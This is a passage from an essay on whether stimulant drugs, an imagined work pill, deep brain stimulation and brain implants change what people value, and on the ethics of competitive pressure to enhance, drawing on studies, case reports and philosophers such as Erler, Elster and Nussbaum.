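The participants in the knapsack trial put in more effort without getting better results, so the drugs may have made them more willing to work rather than more able. Brown University's *With Ritalin and similar medications, the brain focuses on benefits* (2020) describes an experiment in which Andrew Westbrook and colleagues tested this distinction. They scanned the brains of 50 healthy people aged 18 to 43 to measure their natural levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the striatum, a region involved in motivation and action. They then offered each person a series of mental tests for money, and the harder tests paid more. Inverse's *Ritalin study explains the relationship between dopamine and achieving goals* reports that the task was the N-back, in which people watch a sequence of items and say whether each one matches the item a certain number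 of steps earlier.

Everyone did the experiment three times, once on a placebo, once on methylphenidate and once on sulpiride, an antipsychotic that raises dopamine at low doses. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which pill was which. People with low dopamine chose as if they were mainly trying to avoid hard mental work. People whose dopamine was high, either naturally or because of a drug, responded more to the extra money they could earn from a harder test. Michael Frank, one of the senior researchers, said the effect was separate from any change in ability.

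Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hard test pays Ana €2 more than an easy one, and that the extra effort bothers her as much as losing €2.50 would. She picks the easy test. If a drug makes the money feel 20% more attractive and the effort 20% less unpleasant, the extra money feels like €2.40 and the extra effort like a loss of €2.00, so she picks the hard test. She is no better at the test, and she may have the same opinion of how much work a good life should contain. The drug has changed her preference between the tests, but the experiment doesn't show that the drug changes anything deeper.

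Other experiments support this. In one described by Ilieva and Farah, amphetamine made people more willing to do a tedious task, pressing a button with their little finger, for a large but uncertain reward. In another, people rated mathematics as more interesting after taking methylphenidate. *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, a 2026 review, concludes that dopamine helps motivate both physical and mental effort, and cites evidence that dopamine drugs make Parkinson's patients less inclined to avoid demanding mental tasks.

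The people who buy these drugs notice the effect themselves. Scott Vrecko interviewed 24 current and former students who used Adderall to study, and published the results in 2013. Hildt and colleagues report that Vrecko sorted the interviewees' comments about their emotions into four groups: "feeling up", drivenness, interestedness and enjoyment. One interviewee, quoted by Ilieva and Farah, said, "You're interested in what you're doing even if it's boring." Another said that Adderall didn't necessarily make people smarter, and that its main benefit was not minding the work.

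Ilieva and Farah followed this up by surveying 40 students without ADHD who had used stimulants. The students rated the drugs' effects on 14 functions from 1 (extremely impairing) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning no effect. Attention got the highest average, 6.30, but energy (6.18), alertness (6.15) and motivation (6.15) were statistically indistinguishable from it. Task enjoyment got 5.40 and intelligence 4.98. Overall, the ratings for motivation and related feelings were slightly higher than those for thinking. A quarter of the students had used a stimulant only once, and some may have been repeating what they had heard about the drugs. But *Neurocognitive, Autonomic, and Mood Effects of Adderall*, a 2018 pilot trial, found the same pattern in 13 healthy students who didn't know whether they had taken 30 mg of Adderall or a placebo. The drug had large effects on how energised and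 positive they felt and small, mixed effects on how well they thought.

So stimulants do change what healthy people want to do while they are on them, and this seems to be much of their appeal. Claim 3 needs motivation to change only as a side effect, and here it is the main effect. But claim 3 also needs the change to last, and this evidence covers only the time people are on the drug.

### After the drug wears off

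Nobody has measured whether stimulants permanently change what healthy people care about. In 2014 Maslen and colleagues could find no long-term studies of modafinil or methylphenidate users, even on safety. In 2021 Racine and colleagues were still calling for long-term surveys of users' motivation. Westbrook's and Bowman's studies gave participants single doses, and Vrecko's interviewees described how they felt while on the drug.

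There are some hints about what such research might find. Maslen and colleagues cite an American survey in which almost one in 20 people who used prescription stimulants non-medically met the criteria for dependence or abuse. Dependence is a lasting change in what someone wants, but mostly in how much they want the drug, and many dependent people wish they weren't. In *Reflections on Addiction in Students Using Stimulants for Neuroenhancement*, some students said that stimulants made them feel detached, "less sensitive but more automatic", or more inclined to do their own thing. These were again effects of taking the drug, and others in the group felt more cheerful and communicative.

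One student in Mainz cut himself off from his friends while he was taking Ritalin, spent whole days at the university and became depressed. He couldn't tell whether the drug or the isolation was responsible. His story suggests how a stimulant's temporary effects might lead to changes that remain after the person stops taking it. Someone who works through enough evenings on a stimulant may lose the friends they used to spend evenings with, gain a promotion that depends on long hours, and come to think of themselves as a hard worker. But a heavy workload could do the same to someone who had never taken a stimulant.

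Stimulants might also change people's preferences through learning. In a surprise test during the 2025 methylphenidate trial, people had to say which of two images had brought them greater rewards. People tend to place less value on rewards they had to think hard for, and methylphenidate weakened this tendency. If such memories persist, a person might still find demanding work more attractive after the drug wears off. But the test came straight after the learning phase, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

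Finding out whether stimulants change people's values would take a trial in which willing people were randomly assigned to months of a stimulant or a placebo, and were asked what they thought worth doing before they started and again some months after they stopped. Random assignment matters because overcommitted people may be more likely to start taking stimulants, in which case users' values would differ from non-users' even if the drugs had changed nobody. Occasional users might show little change in any case. Most of the students in Mainz took stimulants for two or three weeks around their exams and then stopped, partly because of the side effects, whereas Ana takes her pill every working day for five years.

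An AI assistant could respond to the pill's temporary effect on Ana even if her values stayed the same. If it learned what she likes from her choices at work, all its evidence would come from hours when she was on the pill. It might start to fill her Thursdays with contracts, and she would probably accept them until the pill wore off.

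## An imagined pill that makes people want to work: the ethics of pressure to enhance

As far as anyone knows, stimulants make dull work appealing only for a few hours. Erler imagines some office workers starting to take a more powerful drug, a pill that safely increases their motivation and cuts their need for sleep to four hours a night. It also makes them less interested in everything outside work, including their friends and families. They now find a 120-hour week easy to tolerate. Erler modelled the loss of interest in life outside work on Vrecko's research into Adderall.

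A week has 168 hours, so someone who sleeps four hours a night is awake for 140 of them. A 120-hour job leaves that person 20 hours, just under three a day, for meals, washing, travel and other people. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for only 112 hours and couldn't do the job.

The first users accept this life because they care most about their careers. Their managers reward them with promotions and bonuses, and some of their colleagues start taking the pill too. Soon so many people work 100 hours or more a week that anyone who works less seems to be holding the others back and may lose their job. These hours then become normal across society. Erler expects most people to find this "nightmarish".

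Someone might object that most people, including many employers, want time off and would never let things go so far. Erler hopes this is true. But the people in charge might need little free time, or might set shorter hours for themselves than for their staff, who could slowly get used to working longer.

The story assumes the first three claims in the chain: competition creates pressure, people give in, and the pill changes what they want, at least while they take it. This leaves the ethical question of whether anything is wrong with the pressure to take the pill if it is safe and its users are content.

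### Kinds of pressure

Suppose the pill reaches the firm where Bea and Carl work. If Bea's employer makes taking it part of her job description, that is direct coercion. On Erler's definition, it is also direct coercion if her manager expects her to take it but only hints at this. If the firm merely promotes whoever gets the most done, and those people take the pill, the coercion is indirect.

Erler also distinguishes cases by what happens to people who refuse. Coercion is conditional if they have at least one acceptable alternative, and unconditional if every alternative is so bad that nobody could reasonably expect them to choose it.

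| | Refusers have an acceptable alternative (conditional) | Refusers have none (unconditional) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone requires the pill (direct) | Bea's firm insists on it, but similar firms don't | The law requires it, and refusers go to prison |
| Rivals do better on the pill (indirect) | Bea's firm promotes people who take it, but other firms still offer 40-hour weeks | Almost every job takes 100 hours a week |

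Compulsion is more extreme than any of these because it leaves no choice. A government that secretly put the drug in the water supply would be compelling people to take it.

Conditional coercion can become unconditional as more employers apply the same pressure. While only Bea's firm works 100-hour weeks, she can move to another. Once the whole profession does, she can retrain as a teacher. If schools follow, she may have nowhere to go. Workers who start with few options will reach that point sooner. *Human enhancement and the future of work* (2012), the report of a workshop held by the Royal Society and three other British academies, warns that people may come under pressure to enhance their tolerance of demanding work such as shifts, and that the risk is greatest for those in the weakest position in the labour market.

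Erler doesn't leave it entirely to workers to decide which alternatives are acceptable. Someone who would accept no career except that of a supermodel has expensive tastes, and it is reasonable to answer their complaint by pointing to other jobs. Someone who has grown used to mistreatment, on the other hand, may fail to see that all their options are bad.

Some philosophers would say that indirect coercion isn't coercion. On Alan Wertheimer's account, coercion involves a wrongful threat, and a firm that promotes its most productive staff hasn't threatened anyone. But Bea loses her evenings whatever we call the pressure on her, and pressure that wrongs nobody can still do harm that a government has reason to prevent.

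### Erler's comparison with computers

Erler argues that indirect coercion to enhance is no worse in itself than the pressure to use computers. Neo-Luddites, who reject most modern technology for ethical, religious or personal reasons, miss many opportunities if they live in mainstream society, since some employers take applications only online and many jobs involve email. Erler imagines a neo-Luddite who applies for academic posts but insists on writing by hand or on a typewriter. It would be nice of a university to make allowances, but few people would think that refusing to do so wronged the applicant or should be illegal.

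Erler thinks this common attitude is correct, because the benefits of computers outweigh the pressure to use them. For example, computers speed up medical research and make flying safer. Effective enhancers would bring similar benefits. Doctors would make fewer mistakes at the end of long shifts, lorry drivers would have fewer accidents, and scientists might find treatments sooner. Erler concludes that, other things being equal, people should tolerate indirect coercion to enhance as they tolerate the pressure to use computers, even if that coercion becomes unconditional.

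An obvious difference is that a drug enters the body. Erler agrees that the right to bodily integrity rules out compulsion and most direct coercion, except perhaps where lives are at stake. Some American hospitals have fired staff who refused a flu vaccination on non-medical grounds, because an infected nurse can endanger patients. But Erler thinks a firm that simply prefers productive workers doesn't violate anyone's bodily integrity, even if some of those workers are productive because they take a drug.

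The comparison works best when other people benefit from the extra work. If a pill helps surgeons save more patients, the patients gain even when every surgeon takes it. In the promotion game, the firm fills the same post either way, and if both rivals enhance, the only result is that each loses 20. Most real jobs fall between the two. An argument for tolerating the pressure on surgeons therefore doesn't automatically apply to lawyers who spend their extra hours trying to defeat other lawyers.

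Erler also accepts three kinds of exception in which even indirect coercion is objectionable, one of which is danger to health. Regular amphetamine use can lead to addiction, psychosis, heart problems and, in rare cases, sudden death. If students really needed such drugs to keep up, Erler thinks this might justify a ban, with drug tests if necessary. If an enhancer were dangerous only to an unlucky minority, Erler would keep it on sale and consider giving that minority something like disability benefits, but would not compensate people who abstained on principle.

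Another exception covers drugs that help people adapt to oppressive circumstances, which Erler defines as those that disregard someone's important interests and so deprive them of a significant part of a good life. The work pill is one such drug, and Erler imagines two others. One is a mood enhancer that lets a company's staff work cheerfully through the week of a funeral, so the company cancels bereavement leave. The other keeps call-centre workers pleasant however badly customers insult them. Erler argues that each drug also corrupts its users' emotional lives by removing feelings that suit their situation.

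The last exception is for harmful side effects other than damage to health. A drug for concentration might not wear off in the evening, so its users could never relax at home. Waiters who took a memory enhancer to keep track of orders might be unable to forget unpleasant experiences. Better drugs could remove these objections.

Erler therefore condemns the work pill for what it does to people's lives, not for the pressure to take it. A pill that halved the need for sleep without changing people's motives might be welcome, even if they spent some of the extra time working.

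### The case against tolerating the pressure

Students have reported indirect coercion to researchers, including Cynthia Forlini and Eric Racine (2009). Critics disagree about how much this coercion matters when the drug is safe.

Some people who favour allowing enhancement still want protection from pressure to enhance. Greely and colleagues (2008), in *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy*, argued that competent adults should generally be free to use these drugs, but that policy should discourage indirect coercion and prohibit coercion except in particular occupations where requiring the drugs would make people substantially safer. They warned that a hands-off approach would leave people at the mercy of market forces. But they were willing to reconsider whether enhancement could be required if particular enhancers proved safe and effective enough, so their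 disagreement with Erler may be small. They also noticed that fairness and freedom can conflict. Giving every exam candidate free access to a drug removes the advantage of those who can afford it, but puts more pressure on those who don't want it.

Vincent and Jane, in *Put down the smart drugs*, oppose even enhancers that are safe, cheap and effective. They fear that once doubts about safety disappear, people who abstain will have to justify themselves. For example, they write that in the late 1970s a few classical musicians with severe stage fright began to take beta blockers, which are heart medicines. Others followed, audiences came to expect steadier playing, and musicians without stage fright now wonder whether they need the drugs to compete. Vincent and Jane also describe cabin crew who complained in the media about pressure to work 20-hour shifts and said they would be too tired to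 handle an emergency. If modafinil kept the crew alert, an airline could require the drug instead of hiring more staff.

Erler agrees that losing a choice is bad, but thinks large benefits can outweigh the loss. A deeper disagreement is over whether enhancers in general would lead to long hours, or only the imagined pill. Erler points out that an enhancer could make people more effective without lengthening their day. In *The rise of cognitive enhancers is a mass social experiment*, a later article for The Conversation, Jane and Vincent predict that safe enhancers would still make competitive societies more obsessed with work. They argue that earlier technology could have given people a 15-hour week, but people used the efficiency gains to do more work. This prediction is plausible where rewards depend on producing more than others do. If Bea finishes by four and goes home but Carl works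 until seven, Carl still gets the promotion. The prediction is less plausible for jobs with a fixed amount to do, such as driving a bus route.

Universities are a good place to look for this effect because they count much of what their staff produce. In *Just do(pe) it?*, Matisonn and Brzozowski (2025) respond to a proposal to give cognitive enhancers to researchers working on moral enhancement, so that people's morals can keep up with their growing abilities. They object that academics are already in an arms race over publications and grants. Anyone who becomes more productive faces higher expectations, and people with caring responsibilities, who are disproportionately women, fall further behind.

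Suppose 100 researchers compete for ten grants and each publishes four papers a year. If they all take a pill that raises this to six, there are still only ten grants, but a researcher now needs six papers to have the same chance as before. The world also gets 200 more papers a year. Erler can count these as a benefit if they contain new treatments, but nobody gains if the researchers have only split the same findings into thinner papers. Matisonn and Brzozowski would change how universities measure success, to give weight to things like academics' effect on their students and communities.

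Lindebaum and Langer (2022), in *On the psycho-emotional deficitisation of workers in the age of cognitive enhancement*, suggest that pressure to enhance can change people before they take anything. Workers absorb an ideal of the productive employee, compare themselves with it and feel deficient. Enhancement looks like the cure, but the ideal rises with each improvement, so the feeling returns. Lindebaum and Langer draw on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who thought societies shape people's characters until they want to do what the economy needs. In this view, people driven by conscience and duty work without a supervisor and without the resentment that makes those who work only because they must less efficient.

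Erler's imagined pill uses chemistry to make people want to work, and Fromm thought society does the same by shaping their character. If Fromm was right, competition could cause value drift even with ineffective drugs, since people who buy a useless pill may already have accepted the ideal behind it. Lindebaum and Langer present their account as a conjecture and propose testing it on academics and on people who already use enhancers or are seriously considering them.

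### When the pill removes the complaint

Bea sees her sister every Sunday and dreads losing that, but she takes the pill to keep her job. Five years later she hasn't seen her sister for months, doesn't mind, and says the pill was the best decision she ever made. Most victims of pressure complain about it, but Bea doesn't. Does her later endorsement of the change excuse the pressure that led to it?

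There are reasons to believe her. She has lived both ways, which her younger self had not. People are often grateful for changes they resisted, such as having to learn an instrument as a child. It would also be arrogant to tell a contented adult that she is wrong about her own life.

But approval is good evidence that a change was good only if it would have been less likely had the change been bad. People would approve just as strongly of a pill that made them glad to work without pay. Suppose Bea had changed jobs instead, and that before hearing from her we thought it equally likely that her life had got better or worse. If 80% of people whose lives improve approve of the change, and 20% of people whose lives get worse do, her approval raises the chance that her life is better from 50% to 80%. But if 95% of people on the pill approve of it whether or not it has improved their lives, her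 approval of the pill leaves the chance at 50%.

The younger Bea could still be wrong. She may have overrated those Sundays out of habit, or underrated the pleasure of being very good at something. Her earlier fear and her later contentment each reflect the life she was living at the time, so we need some further test to choose between them.

Philosophers have studied a similar problem called adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the options they have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster starts with Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objects to how this preference arises, through a process that the fox neither chooses nor notices. Someone who deliberately trains themselves to stop wanting what they can't have is different, because they have chosen to shape their own character.

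On this view, the same pill can be acceptable for one person and troubling for another. Some of Erler's first users may be glad to care less about other things, because those things get in the way of their careers. If they know about this effect and want it, they are shaping their own characters. Bea only wanted to keep her job, and her indifference to her sister was a side effect. If the indifference lasts, her values have drifted by the definition used here.

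Elster also thought that what people learn from experience tends to last when their situation changes back, while habituation tends to reverse. So one could offer Bea a 40-hour job at the same salary, let the pill wear off, and ask her again after six months. If she misses her old Sundays, her contentment came from the pill and the pressure. If she still prefers long hours, she may have learned something about herself. She may also have lost touch with everyone she used to see and have only work left. The test can therefore discredit her approval more easily than confirm it.

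Martha Nussbaum asks both what people are able to do and how they came to want what they want. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes women in a poor part of India who lacked enough food and reliably clean water but felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as unjust. Nussbaum thinks everyone should have certain opportunities, including for play and close relationships, whether or not they have learned to ask for them. She doesn't require people to use these opportunities. She notes that someone with time for leisure can choose to be a workaholic, but that this is very different from having no protection against excessive hours.

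On Nussbaum's approach, we don't have to decide whether Bea is really happy. If every job takes 100 hours a week, Bea lacks an opportunity that she ought to have, and her approval doesn't restore it. One objection is that someone has to decide which opportunities go on Nussbaum's list, and a monk or a devoted mathematician might reject that list. Nussbaum can reply that it leaves them free to live as they like. There is a harder problem if Bea has the right to go home at five but the pill has removed her wish to. She has the opportunity on paper, but it is doubtful whether she can still use it, since she would have to want to.

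Erler would answer that the pill corrupts her emotional life even if she approves of the result. That answer requires a standard for which feelings suit a situation. The standard is fairly clear for grief after a death, but much less clear for how often a person should want to see her sister. Erler is also less troubled by drugs that wear off at the end of the working day, because a bereaved employee could then still grieve at home. Such a drug would also let its users judge it every evening with a clear head, though people working 120 hours a week would have little chance to do so.

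The most trustworthy approval would come from someone who knew what the pill would do, wanted it when their job wasn't under threat, and still approved months after stopping. Bea meets none of these conditions. Her approval is a reason not to force her off the pill, but it doesn't excuse the pressure that led her to take it.

The problem also affects Erler's argument about computers, which relies on most people not minding the pressure to use them. Most of those people have spent years adapting to computers. Erler can still point to safer flights and better medicine, which are benefits however people feel about them. But people may accept work email on holiday only because they are used to it.

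### Bans, taxes, refusal and shorter weeks

The simplest remedy is to ban enhancement by healthy people. In 2011 Duke University began treating the unauthorised use of prescription drugs for academic work as cheating. Erler objects that a ban protects the freedom of people who don't want to enhance by restricting the freedom of people who do, so it needs another justification, such as danger to health. A ban might also expand the black market, and some people would still get the drugs from doctors.

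Taxes and licences would discourage enhancement without forbidding it. Dubljević (2012), in *Cognitive Enhancement, Rational Choice and Justification*, analysed the pressure to enhance as a prisoner's dilemma and concluded that neither a ban nor a hands-off policy would be effective or justified. Dubljević (2013), in *Prohibition or Coffee Shops*, described an alternative. To get a licence to buy an approved drug, people would have to pay for a course on its effects, pass an exam and take out extra medical insurance. They would also have a medical test every year and lose their licence if it showed abuse. The government would tax the drug and limit the maker's profits, and the money would go first to medical care for the worst off and then to education. Dubljević thought a moderately permissive policy might suit slow-release methylphenidate, but considered amphetamine and fast-acting methylphenidate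 too dangerous for it.

Dubljević points to tobacco in Norway, where high taxes and a ban on displaying cigarettes in shops accompanied a fall in smoking from about half the population in 1973 to 19% in 2010. Erler replies that people who expect a drug to advance their careers, which smoking doesn't do, will treat a tax on it as an investment. The tax would have to be very high to deter them, and then only the rich might be able to afford enhancement.

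In the promotion game, Bea gains 30 by enhancing, so only a tax above 30 will stop her. If the promotion were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the tax would have to exceed 480. A tax that deterred junior clerks would hardly affect senior bankers. The work pill raises the tax needed to stop Bea, because once she no longer minds the lost evenings, enhancing seems to her to be worth 45. A tax of 40 that would have kept her from starting is then too low to make her stop.

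Workers could also refuse together, as Forlini and Racine, and Vincent and Jane, have suggested. Erler doubts that enough people would join in, since many want to get better at their jobs. Each rival would gain by breaking the agreement, and the people who care most about their careers have the least reason to sign it. Erler still hopes that people would refuse the work pill. Trade unions and professional bodies might help by making refusal visible and punishing those who break the agreement, but they would have to act early, because people who have taken the pill for a year may no longer see any reason to protest.

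Erler's remedy for the work pill is a legal limit on working hours. The European Union's Working Time Directive limits work to an average of 48 hours a week, while the United States has no general maximum. Erler would consider exceptions for a few occupations, so that people could give up free time for an extremely well-paid career, but only if the long hours were unlikely to spread. Erler would use laws modelled on those against disability discrimination to prohibit employers from pressing staff, directly or indirectly, to take the bereavement and call-centre drugs.

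A limit on hours has an advantage over the other remedies because it reduces the reward for taking the pill. If nobody may work more than 48 hours a week, a pill that makes 120 bearable will lead to far fewer promotions, and nobody has to check who is taking it. The limit also gives people on the pill some time away from work, although it can't make them want to use that time.

Limits on employees' hours generally don't protect freelancers such as Ana, however. They also don't stop people from working harder within the 48 hours, or from answering messages at midnight without recording the time. In the United Kingdom, most employees can sign away the weekly limit, and those on the work pill would probably be the first to do so. A waiver would therefore need to come from someone who isn't taking the pill and doesn't risk their job by refusing. The limit would have to be in place before the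 pill became popular, because voters who enjoyed a 100-hour week would have little reason to support it.

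## Brain implants: what patients report and what healthy users are promised

Erler's work pill is imaginary, but some medical treatments have changed what patients want. The best-documented examples are drugs for Parkinson's disease, which kills brain cells that produce dopamine and makes movement slow and difficult. Many patients take dopamine agonists, which act on the same receptors as dopamine. In the 2000s doctors noticed that some patients on these drugs had begun to gamble, shop or pursue sex compulsively.

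The DOMINION study, which Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010, measured how common this was. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers chose 3,090 patients at random from those visiting specialist clinics in the United States and Canada, and interviewed them about their current behaviour. MDedge reported these rates from an earlier conference presentation of the results:

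| Disorder | On a dopamine agonist | Not on one |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

A drug manufacturer supported the study, but it is unlikely to have wanted this result. A bigger problem is that doctors chose who took an agonist, instead of assigning the drug at random. They tend to prescribe agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to these disorders anyway.

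Other evidence makes it likely that the drugs are responsible. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a similar gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4% against 6.9%. The disorders became more common among agonist users over the next two years. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, most such behaviours were more frequent in people taking agonists than in people who had stopped. *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease*, a review, concludes that lowering the dose usually helps. Doctors have seen the same behaviour in people who take agonists for restless legs, so Parkinson's disease can't be the whole explanation.

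So a drug that doctors prescribe for movement can change what someone wants as a side effect, as claim 3 requires. But about five in six agonist users in DOMINION had none of the four disorders, and these studies measured behaviour, not values. A man who bets his savings at night may still think gambling is stupid, and may hide it from his wife for that reason. If the urge fades when his doctor lowers the dose, he will have lost money, but his values may never have changed.

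### Two patients with electrodes in their brains

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place thin electrodes deep in the brain and connect them, by wires under the skin, to a battery-powered pulse generator in the chest. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease, and sometimes for psychiatric disorders that other treatments have not helped. They can adjust the pulses or switch them off, so they can compare the same person with and without stimulation.

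*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man who had received brain stimulation for severe Parkinson's disease three years earlier. He had become manic and grandiose and had run up serious debts. When his doctors changed the settings, his judgement returned, but he could no longer get out of bed. They could find no setting that avoided both problems, so he could live either in a nursing home, bedridden but with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric ward, able to move but manic.

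The doctors put the choice to him with the stimulator off, when they considered him competent to decide. He chose the mania, and they had him committed to the psychiatric hospital, as he wished. His consent was better than Bea's in one respect, because he knew from experience how the stimulator affected him and decided while it was off. But his alternative was lying in bed for the rest of his life, so his choice doesn't show that he thought well of the manic version of himself.

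The other patient, Mr. B., had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) reports that surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, in December 2006. Within six months, with the help of behavioural therapy, his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt so calm and confident that he called himself "Mr. B. II".

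Mr. B. had never cared much about music, and for decades had liked the same Dutch songs, the Beatles and, most of all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years listened to almost nothing else. Whenever the stimulator ran down or went off by accident, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

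Mantione and colleagues did not think this was a new compulsion, because he enjoyed the music and felt no distress if someone stopped him from listening. They suggested that the songs may have suited his new confidence, since he imagined himself as the hero of a film while listening. If so, the electrodes changed his taste indirectly, by changing how he saw himself.

Mr. B.'s case complicates the rule that an effect which wears off isn't drift, although a taste in music is very different from a view of what makes life worth living. Ana's pill wears off every night, so she regularly finds out what she thinks without it, but Mr. B.'s stimulator ran day and night, and his former tastes returned only when the battery failed. For someone who keeps such an implant for life, a change that depends on the current lasts long enough to matter.

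Brain stimulation can alter which treatment a patient chooses. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) argues that doctors should use the reversibility of stimulation to identify the patient's more authentic preferences. This is like taking Bea off the pill and asking her again, but faster. However, turning a device off doesn't reveal a neutral self. With his stimulator off, Mr. B. is at risk of the panic that dominated most of his life, and panic distorts choices too.

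### How far the evidence goes

Stories like these have greatly influenced philosophers. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) searched more than 1,535 articles for evidence that deep brain stimulation alters personality, identity, autonomy and the like. They found a growing number of theoretical papers but very few first-hand studies to support them. In a 2020 reply to their critics, *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, they add that unfounded claims can do harm, since patients who fear becoming someone else may refuse a treatment that would help them.

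They don't rule out such changes, which they call a critical ethical concern, but they object that nobody has reliable instruments for measuring them or for telling whether the stimulation alone is responsible. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, take the criticism seriously but argue that it weakens the claims about personality change without refuting them.

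It isn't easy to isolate the effect of the current. A patient whose tremor or panic has gone may take up work, leave a marriage or quarrel with a carer for reasons that have little to do with electrodes. *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* mentions a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who gave up smoking and lost a good deal of weight after stimulation of the same region as Mr. B.'s. It was unclear whether the electrodes did this directly. (The idea was promising enough for researchers to get funding to try the treatment on eight people addicted to heroin, where changing what the patient wants is the purpose.)

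Gilbert and colleagues are right about frequency, since two case reports are too few to show whether one patient in ten or one in a thousand changes like this. Mr. B.'s case is stronger evidence that stimulation can cause such a change, because his taste changed back each time the current stopped, which ordinary life changes wouldn't explain. Nobody ran a blinded test, but he doesn't seem to have been trying to prove anything when he went back to listening to the Rolling Stones.

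### What implants that read the brain can do

Deep brain stimulators send signals into the brain, whereas most brain-computer interfaces read signals from it. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, cells in the motor cortex still fire, and electrodes there can pick up the activity. Software learns which patterns of activity go with which attempted movements and turns those patterns into commands for a cursor or a robotic arm.

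A swimming accident in 2016 paralysed Noland Arbaugh from the neck down. On 28 January 2024, he received the first Neuralink implant. Vance's *The Merge* describes how a surgeon removed a circle of his skull and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. Before the implant, Arbaugh tapped a screen with a stick held in his mouth. He can now play chess and browse the web by thinking about where the cursor should go.

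Neuralink had implanted its device in more than 30 people by November 2026, when US regulators allowed it to start what the company calls the first US pivotal trial of an implantable interface. Silverman explains in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this allows Neuralink to run the trial but not to sell the device. China's regulator had already approved a device for sale, Neuracle Technology's NEO, on 13 March 2026. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) reports that a Shanghai hospital carried out the first commercial operation on 13 July, on a man who had lost much of the use of his hand in a car accident. NEO's electrodes rest outside the membrane around the brain, and the user controls an external device that moves the hand.

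The fastest devices for communication decode attempted speech. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reached 62 words a minute with a woman who had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. About one word in four was wrong. Sean Metzger and colleagues in San Francisco reached 78 words a minute, at a similar error rate, with a woman who had had a stroke. A year later, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis got 97.5% of words right, at about 32 words a minute in ordinary conversation. *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (Moran, 2026) describes people now using implants at home at speeds "approaching natural conversation", which usually runs at about 150 words a minute.

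Producing 32 words a minute is transformative for someone who can't speak, but Ana can already talk at 150 words a minute and type at 50. She translates 500 words an hour, spending about ten minutes of each hour typing and the other fifty working out what to type. An implant that made typing instantaneous would let her translate 600 words an hour, a gain of 20%. On the price trends set out earlier, that would keep her competitive with an AI system that can do the whole job for an extra 26 days to four months, a small benefit for an operation that opens the skull.

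Competition therefore gives healthy people no reason to get today's implants, and the chain fails at claim 1. Disabled people are in a different position. Arbaugh says in a testimonial on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page that he found work through the implant.

### What companies and governments promise healthy people

Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, has said the company is working towards putting its chip in an "otherwise healthy person" by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Musk has said that Blindsight, an implant that sends images directly to the visual cortex, might eventually give blind people "superhuman vision". The company hoped to implant the first one by the end of 2026 but lists the trial as upcoming. So far it has announced an implant in a blind cat.

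Musk's forecasts have a poor record here. Fortune (2024) reported his confidence, in August of that year, that someone with a Neuralink implant would outperform a professional video-game player within a year or two. The two years are up, and the company's trials are still for people with severe disabilities. In its own account of Arbaugh's first months, Neuralink put his cursor control at 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse. (One bit is the information in a single choice between two equally likely options.)

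Neuralink also plans an interface that both reads from and writes to the brain. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which the company would grow new neurons in a laboratory and place them on top of the brain, where they would extend into the tissue below. Electrodes or a camera would record the neurons' activity, and light would stimulate them. The patent is not evidence that the device works in people.

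Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to start, is at an earlier stage and has so far announced a research programme but no results in people. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts its first funding round at about $252 million, with OpenAI among the investors. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents brain-computer interfaces as a way for "anyone" to interact with AI. *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* (Bowden, 2026) reports that the company plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, without invasive surgery. If this works, it could remove the strongest reason for healthy people to abstain.

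Chinese officials have described workplace uses in more detail. *Chinese regulators aim to accelerate integration of BCI technology with AI* (Li, 2026) covers a plan for Beijing, Tianjin and the surrounding province of Hebei. Medicine comes first, but the regulators also want to promote the monitoring of workers' vital signs, brain-controlled robots, close human-machine collaboration, and applications in education and entertainment. Ming Dong, who directs a brain-interface laboratory in Tianjin, told Li that devices that detect a user's emotions could help language models write more human-like text.

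The plan shows how pressure could arise without surgery or any competitive advantage to the user. A factory might require headsets because managers want the data, which would be direct coercion even if the headsets didn't improve anyone's work.

### The argument for merging with AI

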